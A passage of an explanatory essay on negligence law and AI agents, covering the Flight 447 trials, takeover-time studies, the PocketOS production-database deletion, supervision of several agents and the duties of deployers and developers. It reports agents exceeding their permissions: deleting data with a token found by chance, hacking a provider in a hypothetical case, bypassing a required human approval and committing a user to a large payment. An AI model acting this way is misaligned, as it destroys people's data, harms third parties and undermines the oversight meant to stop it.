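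- The pilot monitoring noticed the climb late, and the pilot flying corrected it too little.
- The crew did not recognise that they were approaching a stall and did not react immediately.
- They never diagnosed the stall itself, so they never took the actions that might have ended it.

The BEA investigates accidents to improve safety and expressly does not apportion blame or liability, so this is not a verdict against the pilots. Its finding that the crew failed to diagnose the stall means that a diagnosis could have changed the outcome. Negligence is a separate question, which would depend on whether a reasonably competent crew with the same training would have made that diagnosis.

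The report also covers causes that predate the flight. The safety of the aircraft depended partly on an assumption that pilots would recognise an approaching stall and respond within seconds, using skills from basic training that most of them would need only a few times in a career, if ever. The BEA made 41 recommendations, on subjects including pilot training, flight simulators, cockpit design, certification and the supervision of airlines. It also noted that all three pilots had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, so any criticism of Air France has to be that the training was inadequate for this emergency.

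### Acquittal in 2023

French prosecutors pursued Airbus, as the manufacturer, and Air France, as the operator, for involuntary manslaughter. This is a criminal offence, but as in a negligence claim, the prosecution must prove both carelessness and a causal connection with the deaths. Investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, but a chamber of the Paris appeal court reversed them in May 2021 and sent both companies to trial.

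The trial court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023. The judge, Sylvie Daunis, still found that Airbus had been negligent in four respects and Air France in one, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). The prosecution failed because "no certain causal link" between the errors and the accident could be proven, the court concluded, according to DW's *France* (2023).

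A court can accept that a company was careless and still acquit it. Suppose that 100 ordinary crews face the emergency on Flight 447 with the training that Air France provided, and all of them crash. With better training, 70 of them would have recovered. There is then a 70 percent chance that the poor training caused any given crash, so a civil claimant who had to show a probability of more than 50 percent would win. But 30 of the crews would have crashed anyway, and nobody can tell whether the crew of Flight 447 was one of those. A criminal court that requires certainty that the poor training caused the crash would therefore have to acquit.

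The numbers are invented, but the BEA's findings about training have the same form. It wrote that a better understanding of high-altitude flight "could have considerably helped the pilots" to anticipate what was happening and descend in time. This is good evidence that training mattered, but the BEA did not find that a better-trained crew would certainly have survived.

### Conviction in 2026

Prosecutors had asked the trial court to drop the charges, but they appealed ten days after the acquittal. At the second trial, from September to November 2025, they sought the maximum penalty. On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus and fined each €225,000, the legal maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). It found them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash (quoted in AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026).

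In the published extracts of its judgment, which runs to more than 400 pages, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) described Airbus's contribution to the accident as indirect but certain. The court found that Airbus's faults included not helping to train crews effectively against the risk. It also found that Air France had failed to provide some of the necessary training, and that the training it did provide was unsuited to the situation the crew met. Airbus had argued that the pilots' errors were the only cause and broke any causal link to the company. The court held that the evidence did not support this argument.

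Both courts therefore looked for a certain causal link, and both had the investigators' reconstruction of the flight. They differed over the role of the pilots' errors. According to AFP, the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". On this view, poor preparation tends to produce confusion in a crew, so the confusion connects the companies to the deaths. The pilots' actions look like the decisive cause if a court starts its account when the autopilot disconnected, but they come near the end of a long sequence if it starts years earlier, with the companies' handling of sensor problems and training. How far back a court should look is a general problem in negligence claims.

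Airlines owe passengers a basic level of compensation without proof of fault, so the conviction did not decide whether the families would receive any. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) puts the fines at only a few minutes of either company's revenue. The judgment mattered mainly for assigning blame. Danièle Lamy, who leads the victims' association and lost a son in the crash, said that the dead pilots had been "rehabilitated". The French airline pilots' union SNPL, whose members might otherwise take the blame for similar accidents, welcomed the decision in its *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

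The conviction may not be final. On the day of the judgment, Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and pointed out that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France also confirmed that it would appeal. RTTNews' *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* reports the airline's similar complaint that earlier proceedings had twice dismissed its criminal liability. The Court of Cassation reviews questions of law and does not rehear the evidence, but Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for the families, told Reuters that another full trial was possible if the court found fault with the judgment.

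### Did the crew have a realistic chance?

Flight 447 illustrates how a supervisor's obvious mistakes can make earlier carelessness harder to connect with the harm. If the pilots had been unconscious, Airbus could not have argued that their actions broke the causal chain. The case is a poor example of a failure without fault, because even the court that acquitted the companies found both careless.

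The evidence on whether the crew had a realistic chance of avoiding the crash is mixed. In their favour, the displays and alarms misled them at several important moments, and a captain with nearly 11,000 hours of experience did not recognise the stall either. Sarter and Woods's experiment showed that experienced pilots can have large gaps in their knowledge that appear only in unusual situations. Against them, the speed readings came back quickly, one copilot noticed the climb in time to ask for a descent, and the stall warning was correct. Crews from other incidents told investigators that they had doubted the same warning, and they had evidently survived, so losing the speed readings did not make a crash inevitable.

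The best way to find out would be to put many ordinary crews through the same emergency in a simulator without warning them. If most crashed, it would be hard to call the Flight 447 crew careless, and the case against the companies that trained and equipped them would be stronger. If most recovered, the pilots' conduct would seem to explain more of the crash. The test would be difficult now because airline pilots know about Flight 447, and many have trained for similar emergencies.

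The published reasoning supports the claim that the companies' failures contributed to the crash better than the claim that the companies were "solely" responsible for it. The pilots' inputs were plainly also a cause. The court may have meant only that the pilots' errors did not reduce the companies' responsibility. The pilots were dead and were not defendants, so the court did not need to decide their share of the blame.

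Woods and Sarter warn that people who know how an accident ended find it hard to understand how anyone could have missed the signs. Their point is about crews, but it applies equally to companies. The judges in 2026 knew that blocked speed sensors had led to 228 deaths, and that knowledge makes any earlier sensor problem look like a warning that Airbus and Air France ignored. A fair assessment would have to be based on how serious those problems looked before June 2009, among all the other faults the two companies were dealing with.

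## When an agent acts faster than anyone can stop it

Two lengths of time, the window and the takeover time, determine whether a supervisor could have prevented an accident. The window runs from the first sign of trouble that a person could perceive to the moment when nobody can undo the harm. The takeover time is how long a person needs to notice the sign, understand it and act. If the takeover time is longer than the window, even a perfectly attentive supervisor will fail. In the invented robot collision, the window was 1.5 seconds and the takeover time was about 5 seconds, so the supervisor could not have prevented the accident. The crew of Flight 447 had a window of nearly two minutes, which is why people can still argue about what they should have done.

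A robot also takes time to brake after someone tells it to, which uses up part of the window. Takeover times vary so much between people and situations that the comparison often gives a probability instead of a yes or no.

### How long people take to regain control

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators. Gold, Damböck and colleagues reported an early experiment in *Take over!* (2013). They put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h, told them the system was flawless, and gave them a distracting task on a screen. Then the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing a crash that blocked the lane, and a tone signalled the driver to take over. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the crash, and half had 7.

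When drivers had 5 seconds to take over, they first braked deliberately after an average of 2.06 seconds. When they had 7 seconds, they did so after 3.10. Deliberate steering began after 2.27 and 3.65 seconds, respectively. Drivers used some of the extra time before responding, so takeover time is not a fixed human limit.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) gathered 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives the overall average as 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual conditions ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning was a sound or a vibration. A handheld device or a task that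 occupied their eyes slowed them down. Age had no consistent effect.

Those figures describe groups. Martens and Zhang cautioned in a 2020 lecture, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individuals could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from the outliers. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) timed 26 drivers who were under no time pressure and were either reading a newspaper or monitoring the car. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, and those who were reading were slower and varied more. Some of the slow drivers were presumably in no hurry, so the 25.7-second figure is a poor guide to emergencies. But the researchers still advised designers, in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), to plan for the range of times and not only the average.

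Suppose ten supervisors face the same emergency and need 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 18 seconds to take over. If they have 6 seconds, two of them will be too late, even though the average is 5 seconds. An investigator who compared the 6 seconds only with the average would wrongly conclude that those two had enough time.

The same research makes the robot case less clear-cut. Gold's faster group needed about 2 seconds to start braking, even with an alarm, so a supervisor with 1.5 seconds and no alarm is very unlikely to steer a robot around a cyclist. The supervisor might have time to press a stop button, however. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 0.87 seconds on average to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign. If the supervisor reacted as quickly, the robot would have about 0.6 seconds left in which to stop. Whether the supervisor could have intervened therefore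 depends partly on the task and the controls that the deployer provided.

### Why a fast takeover can still be a bad one

Researchers in these studies usually stop timing when the driver first deliberately moves the wheel or a pedal, which may be the wrong movement. Only a minority of the drivers in Gold's experiment looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had left the next lane empty, but on a real road there could have been a car in the blind spot. Three drivers with 5 seconds' warning unnecessarily stopped or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

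The drivers also handled the car roughly. With 5 seconds' warning, their maximum acceleration averaged 6.81 metres per second squared, compared with 2.89 for people who encountered the same crash while driving manually. With 7 seconds, the figures were 5.67 and 1.78. The manual groups contained only five and eight people, but the differences were large and statistically significant. The two extra seconds of warning did not reduce acceleration by a statistically significant amount.

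For this reason, researchers recommend much longer warnings than the takeover times alone would suggest. Liang and colleagues compared the two across ten studies and found that the recommended warning time exceeded the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds by 6 seconds. They also warn against requests that come too early, which drivers may mistake for false alarms and ignore.

Records from real roads support this. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines takeovers in ordinary cars with driver assistance. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of those cases, the minimum time to collision (how soon the two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed) was shorter in the 5 seconds after the switch-off than in the 5 seconds before. When drivers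 braked, the minimum came an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The takeovers may still have been right, since the gap might have closed even further without them. But the danger often kept growing for a second or so after the driver had control, so a sufficient window has to include that time too.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one those firms relied on. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway stored the database.

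The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into mismatched login details. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. To do this it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage its web domains and, Crane wrote, had no idea that it also permitted deletions. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, through which programs give instructions to Railway's servers. According to Crane, the request took 9 seconds to delete the production data and the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

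The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway confirmed the main points. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The two accounts differ on other matters:

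- **Access rights.** Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace or project, but conceded that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Neither of those limits would have confined a token to managing domains, so a token for the production project might still have been able to delete its database.
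- **Backups.** Crane believed that the recent ones were gone. Railway also kept off-site copies in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.
- **Recovery.** Abdelwahab wrote that the customer got all its data back. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports a remaining three-month gap. That probably describes the old backup that PocketOS used in the meantime, because Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS relied on that backup only until Railway recovered the data two days later.

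Computing also mentions a 30-hour outage, as does an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The number seems to come from Crane's remark that more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion. By then, his customers were working again from the old backup.

Cursor and Anthropic had made no public statement when The Deep Dive published its report. Crane complained that Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands, and that the agent had ignored explicit safety rules in the project's settings. He quoted what he called the agent's confession, which listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to treat such details with caution. A language model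 asked to explain an action will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The command itself is much better evidence, and both companies published it.

The 9 seconds, the staging task, the token's original purpose and the harm to the rental firms all come from Crane's account. He had good reason to direct attention to his suppliers, as Railway did to emphasise the recovery.

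### Was there time to intervene?

Nine seconds is longer than most takeover times in the driving studies, but those drivers had an alarm and familiar controls. Someone watching the PocketOS agent would have seen a line of code containing a volume's identification number, with nothing to show that the volume held production data. They would have had to work that out and stop the agent before it sent the request. If the nine seconds passed on Railway's servers after the request was sent, stopping the agent would have achieved nothing. The agent's search for a token in an unrelated file was an earlier sign of trouble, but Crane doesn't say when this happened or whether anyone was watching.

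The answer changes if the potential rescuer is Railway. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within 10 minutes. The Deep Dive reports that Cooper stepped in on Sunday evening and restored the data within an hour. Much of the harm to the rental firms happened on Saturday morning, when customers turned up. If Railway could have done the same work on Friday evening, it could have prevented most of that harm, long after the 9 seconds had passed. The hour may not include the time Railway spent finding out that recovery was possible, so the chance to prevent the harm is easier to see now than it was that Friday.

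Harm can also build up gradually, in which case even a late intervention can prevent some of it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it deleted them at a steady rate of about 480 a second, someone who stopped it after 30 seconds would have saved about 33,600. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, a single request deleted everything.

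### Earlier choices that would have helped

Several decisions that PocketOS and Railway made before that Friday left little time to stop the agent. The next section covers the legal question of whether any of those decisions was negligent.

| Earlier choice | A different choice | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A token with full access was stored where the agent could read it | Store it elsewhere, or limit it to managing domains | Railway's servers refuse the request, and nobody has to react |
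| The API deleted volumes without confirmation | Require a person to confirm by another channel | The agent waits until someone answers |
| Deletions through the API took effect immediately | Delay them by 48 hours | The window grows from seconds to two days |
| The only recent backups that PocketOS knew of were in the same volume | Keep a daily copy with another provider | PocketOS loses at most a day of records |

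The third choice stands out because Railway already had the safeguard. Customers who deleted a volume through its website dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but the API had no such delay. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer reported on Railway's support forum that they had deleted the wrong production volume through the same API (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour period applied only to the dashboard.

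Railway extended the delay to the API within days of the PocketOS deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) gives the reason: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." Yet the earlier customer, apparently a person making an ordinary mistake, had not hesitated enough. The lack of a delay was already dangerous, and agents made harm more likely.

Computing reports that many people on X partly blamed PocketOS for giving critical work to an agent known to make mistakes. Most of Crane's proposed remedies are changes for suppliers to make, including confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself. He also argued that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems receiving its commands have to enforce the limits. The incident supports this argument, since the agent deleted the data despite its instructions.

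### Supervising many agents at once

Now suppose the supervisor watches several agents instead of one, looking at each agent's screen for 5 seconds in turn. The supervisor notices any problem on the screen immediately but needs 5 seconds to stop it. If a harmful action becomes irreversible after 9 seconds, the supervisor must see it within the first 4.

With *n* agents, a full round takes 5*n* seconds. The supervisor succeeds only if the harmful action begins during the 5-second look at that agent or in the 4 seconds before it. With two or more agents, the chance of success is therefore 9 ÷ (5*n*). The last column below assumes that each agent takes one harmful action a month.

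| Agents | Seconds unseen between looks | Chance of stopping a harmful action | Harmful actions missed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 15 | 45% | 2.2 |
| 12 | 55 | 15% | 10.2 |
| 30 | 145 | 6% | 28.2 |

Going from 4 agents to 12 triples the number of harmful actions but more than quadruples the number missed. These numbers are invented. Real supervisors would do worse because they would overlook some errors, but they could do better by spending more time on the riskiest agents. An alarm that pointed to the right screen would help most, since the supervisor would then need only 5 of the 9 seconds. But an agent that classifies a deletion as a sensible repair will not set off the alarm, so something else would have to.

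When agents must ask permission before acting, the supervisor no longer has to rush to stop them, but their requests can form a queue. If each agent requests six decisions an hour and each decision takes a minute, 10 agents fill the supervisor's hour. Twelve agents make 72 requests an hour, so either they wait longer and longer or the supervisor cuts each decision to 50 seconds. Keeping up with 30 agents would leave 20 seconds per decision.

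### What delays, undo and approvals cost

A delay gives people more time to intervene. Forty-eight hours is 19,200 times as long as 9 seconds, and it is enough time to ask a colleague or sleep on the problem. The main cost is often storage. Suppose a company deletes 1,000 gigabytes a day and pays $0.10 a month for each gigabyte it keeps. A 48-hour delay would mean storing an extra 2,000 gigabytes, at $200 a month. The delay would pay for itself if it prevented one $200,000 loss every 83 years.

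Delaying deletion also has drawbacks that are harder to price. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer called meirelon saw supposedly deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed, and kept repeating it. An agent could easily make the same mistake. Delays are also a nuisance when someone needs data gone quickly, for example after publishing private records by accident.

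A delay helps only if someone notices in time. If the PocketOS agent had started a 48-hour grace period on Friday afternoon, a company that closed for the weekend would have found on Monday that it had expired. Railway emails a restoration link when it queues a deletion, which helps if someone reads the email. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which apparently no one was supervising the agent. Then the grace period has to last until someone next opens the files.

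Approval steps make the agent wait for a decision, but they take the supervisor's time and judgement. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and the supervisor spends a minute on each, approving them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If only two of the actions are irreversible, approving just those takes two minutes, and the supervisor is less likely to start agreeing to everything out of habit. This depends on correctly identifying the irreversible actions, whichever route the agent takes to them. A confirmation box on Railway's dashboard would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent never used the dashboard.

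Physical agents have fewer of these options, because a backup can't undo a cyclist's injury. The deployer can give the supervisor more time by slowing the robot. Suppose the robot is travelling at 4 metres a second and swerves when the cyclist is 6 metres away. Ignoring the cyclist's own movement, that gives the 1.5-second window. At 1 metre a second the window would be 6 seconds, just enough for a supervisor who needs 5, but a 2-kilometre delivery would take 33 minutes instead of 8. An automatic brake that stopped the robot within a second would protect the cyclist even at 4 metres a second, without relying on the supervisor.

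## How a negligence claim fails at each step

The cyclist in the hypothetical collision could sue the supervisor, the deployer and the developer, and each would have a different defense. The supervisor had too little time to react, the deployer used a well-tested robot as its maker instructed, and the developer could not have known that the robot would swerve at that moment. A court that accepts all three defenses will dismiss every claim, although some claims come much closer to succeeding than others.

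### The claim against the supervisor

Someone who can steer a machine along a street very probably owes the people there a duty of care, as a driver does. The claim fails at breach, because reasonable care does not require anything that no competent person could do in the time available.

Suppose instead that the supervisor was reading messages on a phone. That is careless, so the cyclist can prove breach. But the cyclist must also prove causation, which means showing that the collision would not have happened but for the carelessness. The claim fails at this step because the collision would have happened even if the supervisor had been watching closely.

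A longer window changes the result. Eight of the ten supervisors described in the previous section could take over within 6 seconds. If a distracted supervisor had 6 seconds, and nobody knows how fast that person usually reacts, there is an 80 percent chance that paying attention would have prevented the collision, which is enough for a civil court. An attentive supervisor who needs 18 seconds could still be found negligent, because the standard of care is objective and a court may make no allowance for someone slower than a competent supervisor should be.

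Few supervisors could pay $200,000, so the main reason to sue one is to hold the employer vicariously liable. That works only if the supervisor did something wrong. Otherwise, the cyclist has to show that the deployer itself was careless.

### Why AI strains the reasonable-user standard

The law professor Andrew Selbst examined this kind of defendant in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020). Most scholars of AI and tort had concentrated on fully autonomous robots, which have no user to blame. Selbst wrote about AI that assists a person, with examples from medicine, financial advice, data security and semi-autonomous cars. The law still judges that person's conduct, but Selbst argues that AI makes this hard by putting inscrutable, unintuitive and statistical code between a decision and its consequences.

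Users cannot predict individual errors. A doctor may know that a diagnostic tool is wrong in 2 percent of cases but not which ones. The overall error rate is foreseeable, but a court has to decide whether this doctor should have doubted this result. People also have limited attention and react slowly. If most people would fail at a task, a standard based on the reasonable user will excuse most of those who fail. Selbst adds that AI brings new security weaknesses into decisions that used to involve no software, and that its errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

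Selbst thought regulation might help negligence law cope, but that oversight that does not depend on individual fault would probably work better. The argument is strongest for users like the cyclist's supervisor, who had no control over the robot's design or the length of the window. It is weaker for a company that chose the tool, knows its error rate and can change how people use it.

### How much care is enough

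The Learned Hand formula is the best-known way to decide what a company in that position should have done. A party must take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

The American judge Learned Hand set out a test for negligence in 1947 in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard.

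Suppose, for simplicity, that one company makes and runs a fleet of delivery robots. Without further precautions, the robots would hit 12 cyclists a year, with an average loss of $200,000 per collision. The table takes the precautions in order and compares the annual cost of each with the losses it would prevent. The figures are invented.

| Precaution | Annual cost (*B*) | Collisions prevented | Loss prevented (*P* × *L*) | Required? | Collisions left |
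|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down near cycle lanes | $300,000 | 5 | $1,000,000 | Yes | 7 |
| Fit automatic brakes | $400,000 | 4 | $800,000 | Yes | 3 |
| Give every robot its own supervisor | $900,000 | 1 | $200,000 | No | 3 |
| End the service | $2,000,000 | 3 | $600,000 | No | 3 |

The company has to slow the robots and fit the brakes. The robots will still injure three cyclists a year, causing $600,000 in losses, but the company will not have been negligent towards any of them. If ending the service were to cost customers and the company only $500,000 a year, less than the losses from the injuries, running the robots at all would be negligent.

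If the company skips both required precautions, there will be 12 collisions, nine of which the precautions would have prevented. Each cyclist can show a 75 percent chance that the company's carelessness caused the injury. If nobody can tell which three collisions would have happened anyway, all 12 cyclists can win, and the company owes $2.4 million. If it spends $700,000 on the precautions instead, it owes nothing. This gives the company a strong reason to take reasonable care, but the three cyclists it still injures each year lose the claims they would have had against a careless company.

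English judges weigh similar considerations, usually without calculating, and they do not always require people to prevent a harm they could have foreseen. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it injured a woman standing in the road. The House of Lords held that the club could have foreseen such an accident but was not negligent, because the risk was so small.

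The formula is harder to apply when nobody knows *P* or *B*. Htin gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns no human can see. A doctor can't check the result by eye, so the burden of checking is effectively infinite, and the doctor is not negligent under the formula. The hospital may still be negligent, because it could test the tool on patients whose diagnoses it already knows.

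### The claim against the deployer

The deployer chose the robots' routes, speed and staffing, so a court is likely to find that it owed the cyclist a duty. To prove breach and causation, the cyclist has to name a precaution that the deployer failed to take, that was worth its cost, and that could have prevented this collision. Many precautions fail one of these tests. A $10 flag on each robot might be worth buying for the whole fleet, but it would not have stopped a robot from swerving. Another supervisor would cost far more and would still need about 5 seconds to respond.

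The cyclist's best argument is that the deployer should have used a lower speed, which would have given the supervisor time to intervene but would also have slowed deliveries. Whether the deployer was careless then depends on how many collisions the lower speed would prevent across the city and how much the delay would cost. The maker's instructions permitted the higher speed, which is evidence that the deployer acted reasonably, although a court could decide that the instructions were inadequate.

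English law may offer the cyclist another route. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) lists operations that endanger people on the highway and a hospital's duty to its patients as examples of non-delegable duties. If running delivery robots counts as such an operation, the deployer could not escape liability by blaming the robot's maker. But the traditional highway cases are about works such as digging up a street, and judges have been reluctant to extend them to ordinary traffic. These cases also typically make a company liable for a contractor's carelessness, which is of little use to the cyclist if the contractor was careful too.

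### The claim against the developer

A firm that builds a robot for city streets can expect it to meet cyclists, so duty is again unlikely to be the obstacle. Duty is a more serious obstacle in a claim against the developer of a general-purpose model that another firm has built into a product. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the UK taskforce's July 2026 statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, addresses unintended harm. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, summarises its conclusions in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* According to that summary, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable if it was careless, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually will not be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others tested too little.

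*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports a more detailed discussion of the same problem by lawyers there. IMDA, a government body, brought together more than 20 people from universities, law firms, government and industry, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Singapore's courts require "proximity", a sufficiently close and direct relationship between the parties, before they recognise a duty of care. The group doubted that a company supplying an agent to consumers was close enough to every stranger the agent might affect, because finding proximity there would almost impose a duty towards the whole world. The arguments for proximity are that developers intend people to use their products at scale and that users expect developers to keep repairing security flaws after release.

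This would be a particular problem for the business that lost its order records, because its loss is purely economic. Its claim may fail at the duty step, before anyone considers how the agent came to delete the records.

The cyclist's claim is more likely to depend on breach. If automatic brakes would have cost $400,000 a year and prevented four collisions, a competent developer would have fitted them, and a developer that didn't was negligent. If the robot had good brakes that failed to react to an unusual swerve, the cyclist has to argue that the developer should have tested or trained the robot more. That is hard to prove because, as members of the Singapore group pointed out, nobody can say in general how many examples are enough to train a model properly, or how varied they need to be. The cyclist might prove that the developer used 10 million examples but still have no way to show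 that a reasonable developer would have used 11 million.

Even a careless developer may argue that something the robot learned later caused the swerve. APIL, a British association of lawyers who represent injured people, raised this possibility in response to a draft of the UK statement. If a court treated the system's learning as a new event that broke the chain of causation, injured people could be left without redress. The taskforce, however, thinks greater autonomy makes a developer more likely to be liable. According to Whittaker, courts can relax the "but for" test by asking whether a defendant materially contributed to the damage, although this helps only against a developer who was careless.

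### Can anyone foresee what an agent will do?

The IMDA paper distinguishes between foreseeing that an agent could cause harm at all, foreseeing the type of harm, and foreseeing the manner in which it happens. Courts generally require the risk of harm to be foreseeable before they recognise a duty, and the type of harm to be foreseeable before they award damages. They don't usually require the manner to be foreseeable.

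For example, a company deploys an agent to trade on its behalf, and the agent steals from other people's accounts. The company may never have imagined the theft, but it knew that a trading agent could lose money. If a court treats financial loss as the type of harm, the company cannot argue that the harm was unforeseeable. "When Nobody Is at Fault" concedes that the line between type and manner can be a fine one. A court could describe the type of harm as "financial loss" or as "financial loss from bad trades". Depending on how broad the description is, almost everything or almost nothing is foreseeable.

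The robot's swerve is an easy case by this test. Physical injury to a road user is the type of harm that a robot on a street might cause, and it doesn't matter that nobody predicted the swerve. Software agents with broad access are harder cases. The Singapore group discussed an invented case about Alice, who uses a company's agent as a personal assistant. She tells it to sign up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight, and to ask her before doing anything sensitive. The agent can't get the document with her details because the cloud provider storing it is down for maintenance. It reasons that Alice is asleep and that the class may fill up, so it hacks into the provider's servers. The provider loses money, and other customers' private documents become public, which leads to identity theft.

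The group thought it arguable that hacking was such an abnormal escalation from everyday errands like making a booking that the losses were too remote for anyone to recover. Members who disagreed replied that everyone knows agents do unexpected things, so the unpredictability is itself foreseeable. The paper notes that this reply is difficult to sustain because the legal test requires a defined type of harm to be foreseeable, and knowing that something unforeseen might happen is not enough.

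The reply is stronger when it relies on specific, recorded behaviour. One member described a real agent that had fixed a software bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step. A developer who has seen several incidents like this can foresee that an agent may bypass a person who doesn't answer. Hacking to make a booking would then look like an extreme example of a known problem.

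Alice's case also shows how causation can fail. Even if she should have written stricter instructions, they would probably have made no difference, because the agent's written reasoning, if accurate, suggests that it understood her instruction and set it aside.

The group thought everyone involved in Alice's case might have taken reasonable care and the hack could still have happened. Most members still believed existing law could deal with many incidents involving agents. They left open who should pay when nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

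### Looking for an earlier mistake

Many lawyers would resist the conclusion that nobody was at fault, because a close look often reveals an earlier careless decision. The Singapore group generally thought that a deployer can fall below the standard of care by choosing the wrong use for an agent. Some members noted that autonomy is a design choice. Someone who lets a booking agent act on any website, when they could have restricted it, may have accepted the risk of what follows.

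Fault might also lie in how the supervisor's job was designed. In high-stakes work, the duty Htin proposes for the deployer could mean making people reach their own view before they see the machine's. A judge, for example, would write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a computer's risk score. The duty could also mean showing when a system is working outside the conditions it was trained for, and rehearsing failures with staff. The developer would have to supply a system that people can oversee. If a harm was unexplained, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could prove it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both the developer and the deployer would have to monitor the system after release and report serious failures.

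These duties would help the cyclist because a deployer that had studied its supervisors could no longer claim that they were a safeguard against sudden swerves, and would have had to consider brakes or lower speeds instead. But a developer that could produce the right documents would have a strong defence even if its robot injured someone. Htin regards this protection for careful companies as an advantage of negligence over strict liability, but it would hurt the cyclist's claim by making it easier to establish that nobody was at fault.

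In software cases, the earlier mistake most likely to support a negligence claim is giving an agent too much access. PocketOS could easily have moved the token that its agent found. Railway added a delay to deletions made through its API within days of the incident, so the burden of that precaution was evidently manageable. American courts generally do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence, because companies might then hesitate to make repairs. A claimant could instead point to the delay that Railway already applied to deletions made through its dashboard.

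Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, offers a method for finding the step at which an agent exceeded its authority. Yao distinguishes between using AI as a tool, planning jointly with it, and "autonomous drift", in which the agent pursues an aim that no person gave it. A court would use the log of the interaction to classify the particular step that did the harm, by asking:

- whether a person had set an overall objective;
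- whether a chain of subgoals connected that objective to the harmful step;
- whether the step was within the agent's permissions;
- whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without confirmation.

Yao takes one example from a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Yao does not count this as drift, because the sponsorship was a means to the end Heyneman had chosen. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor. Such a person specifies the result but not the method, and is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. Responsibility would tend to fall on whoever supplied an agent that could commit its user to a large payment without asking. Heyneman would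 bear a share if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts.

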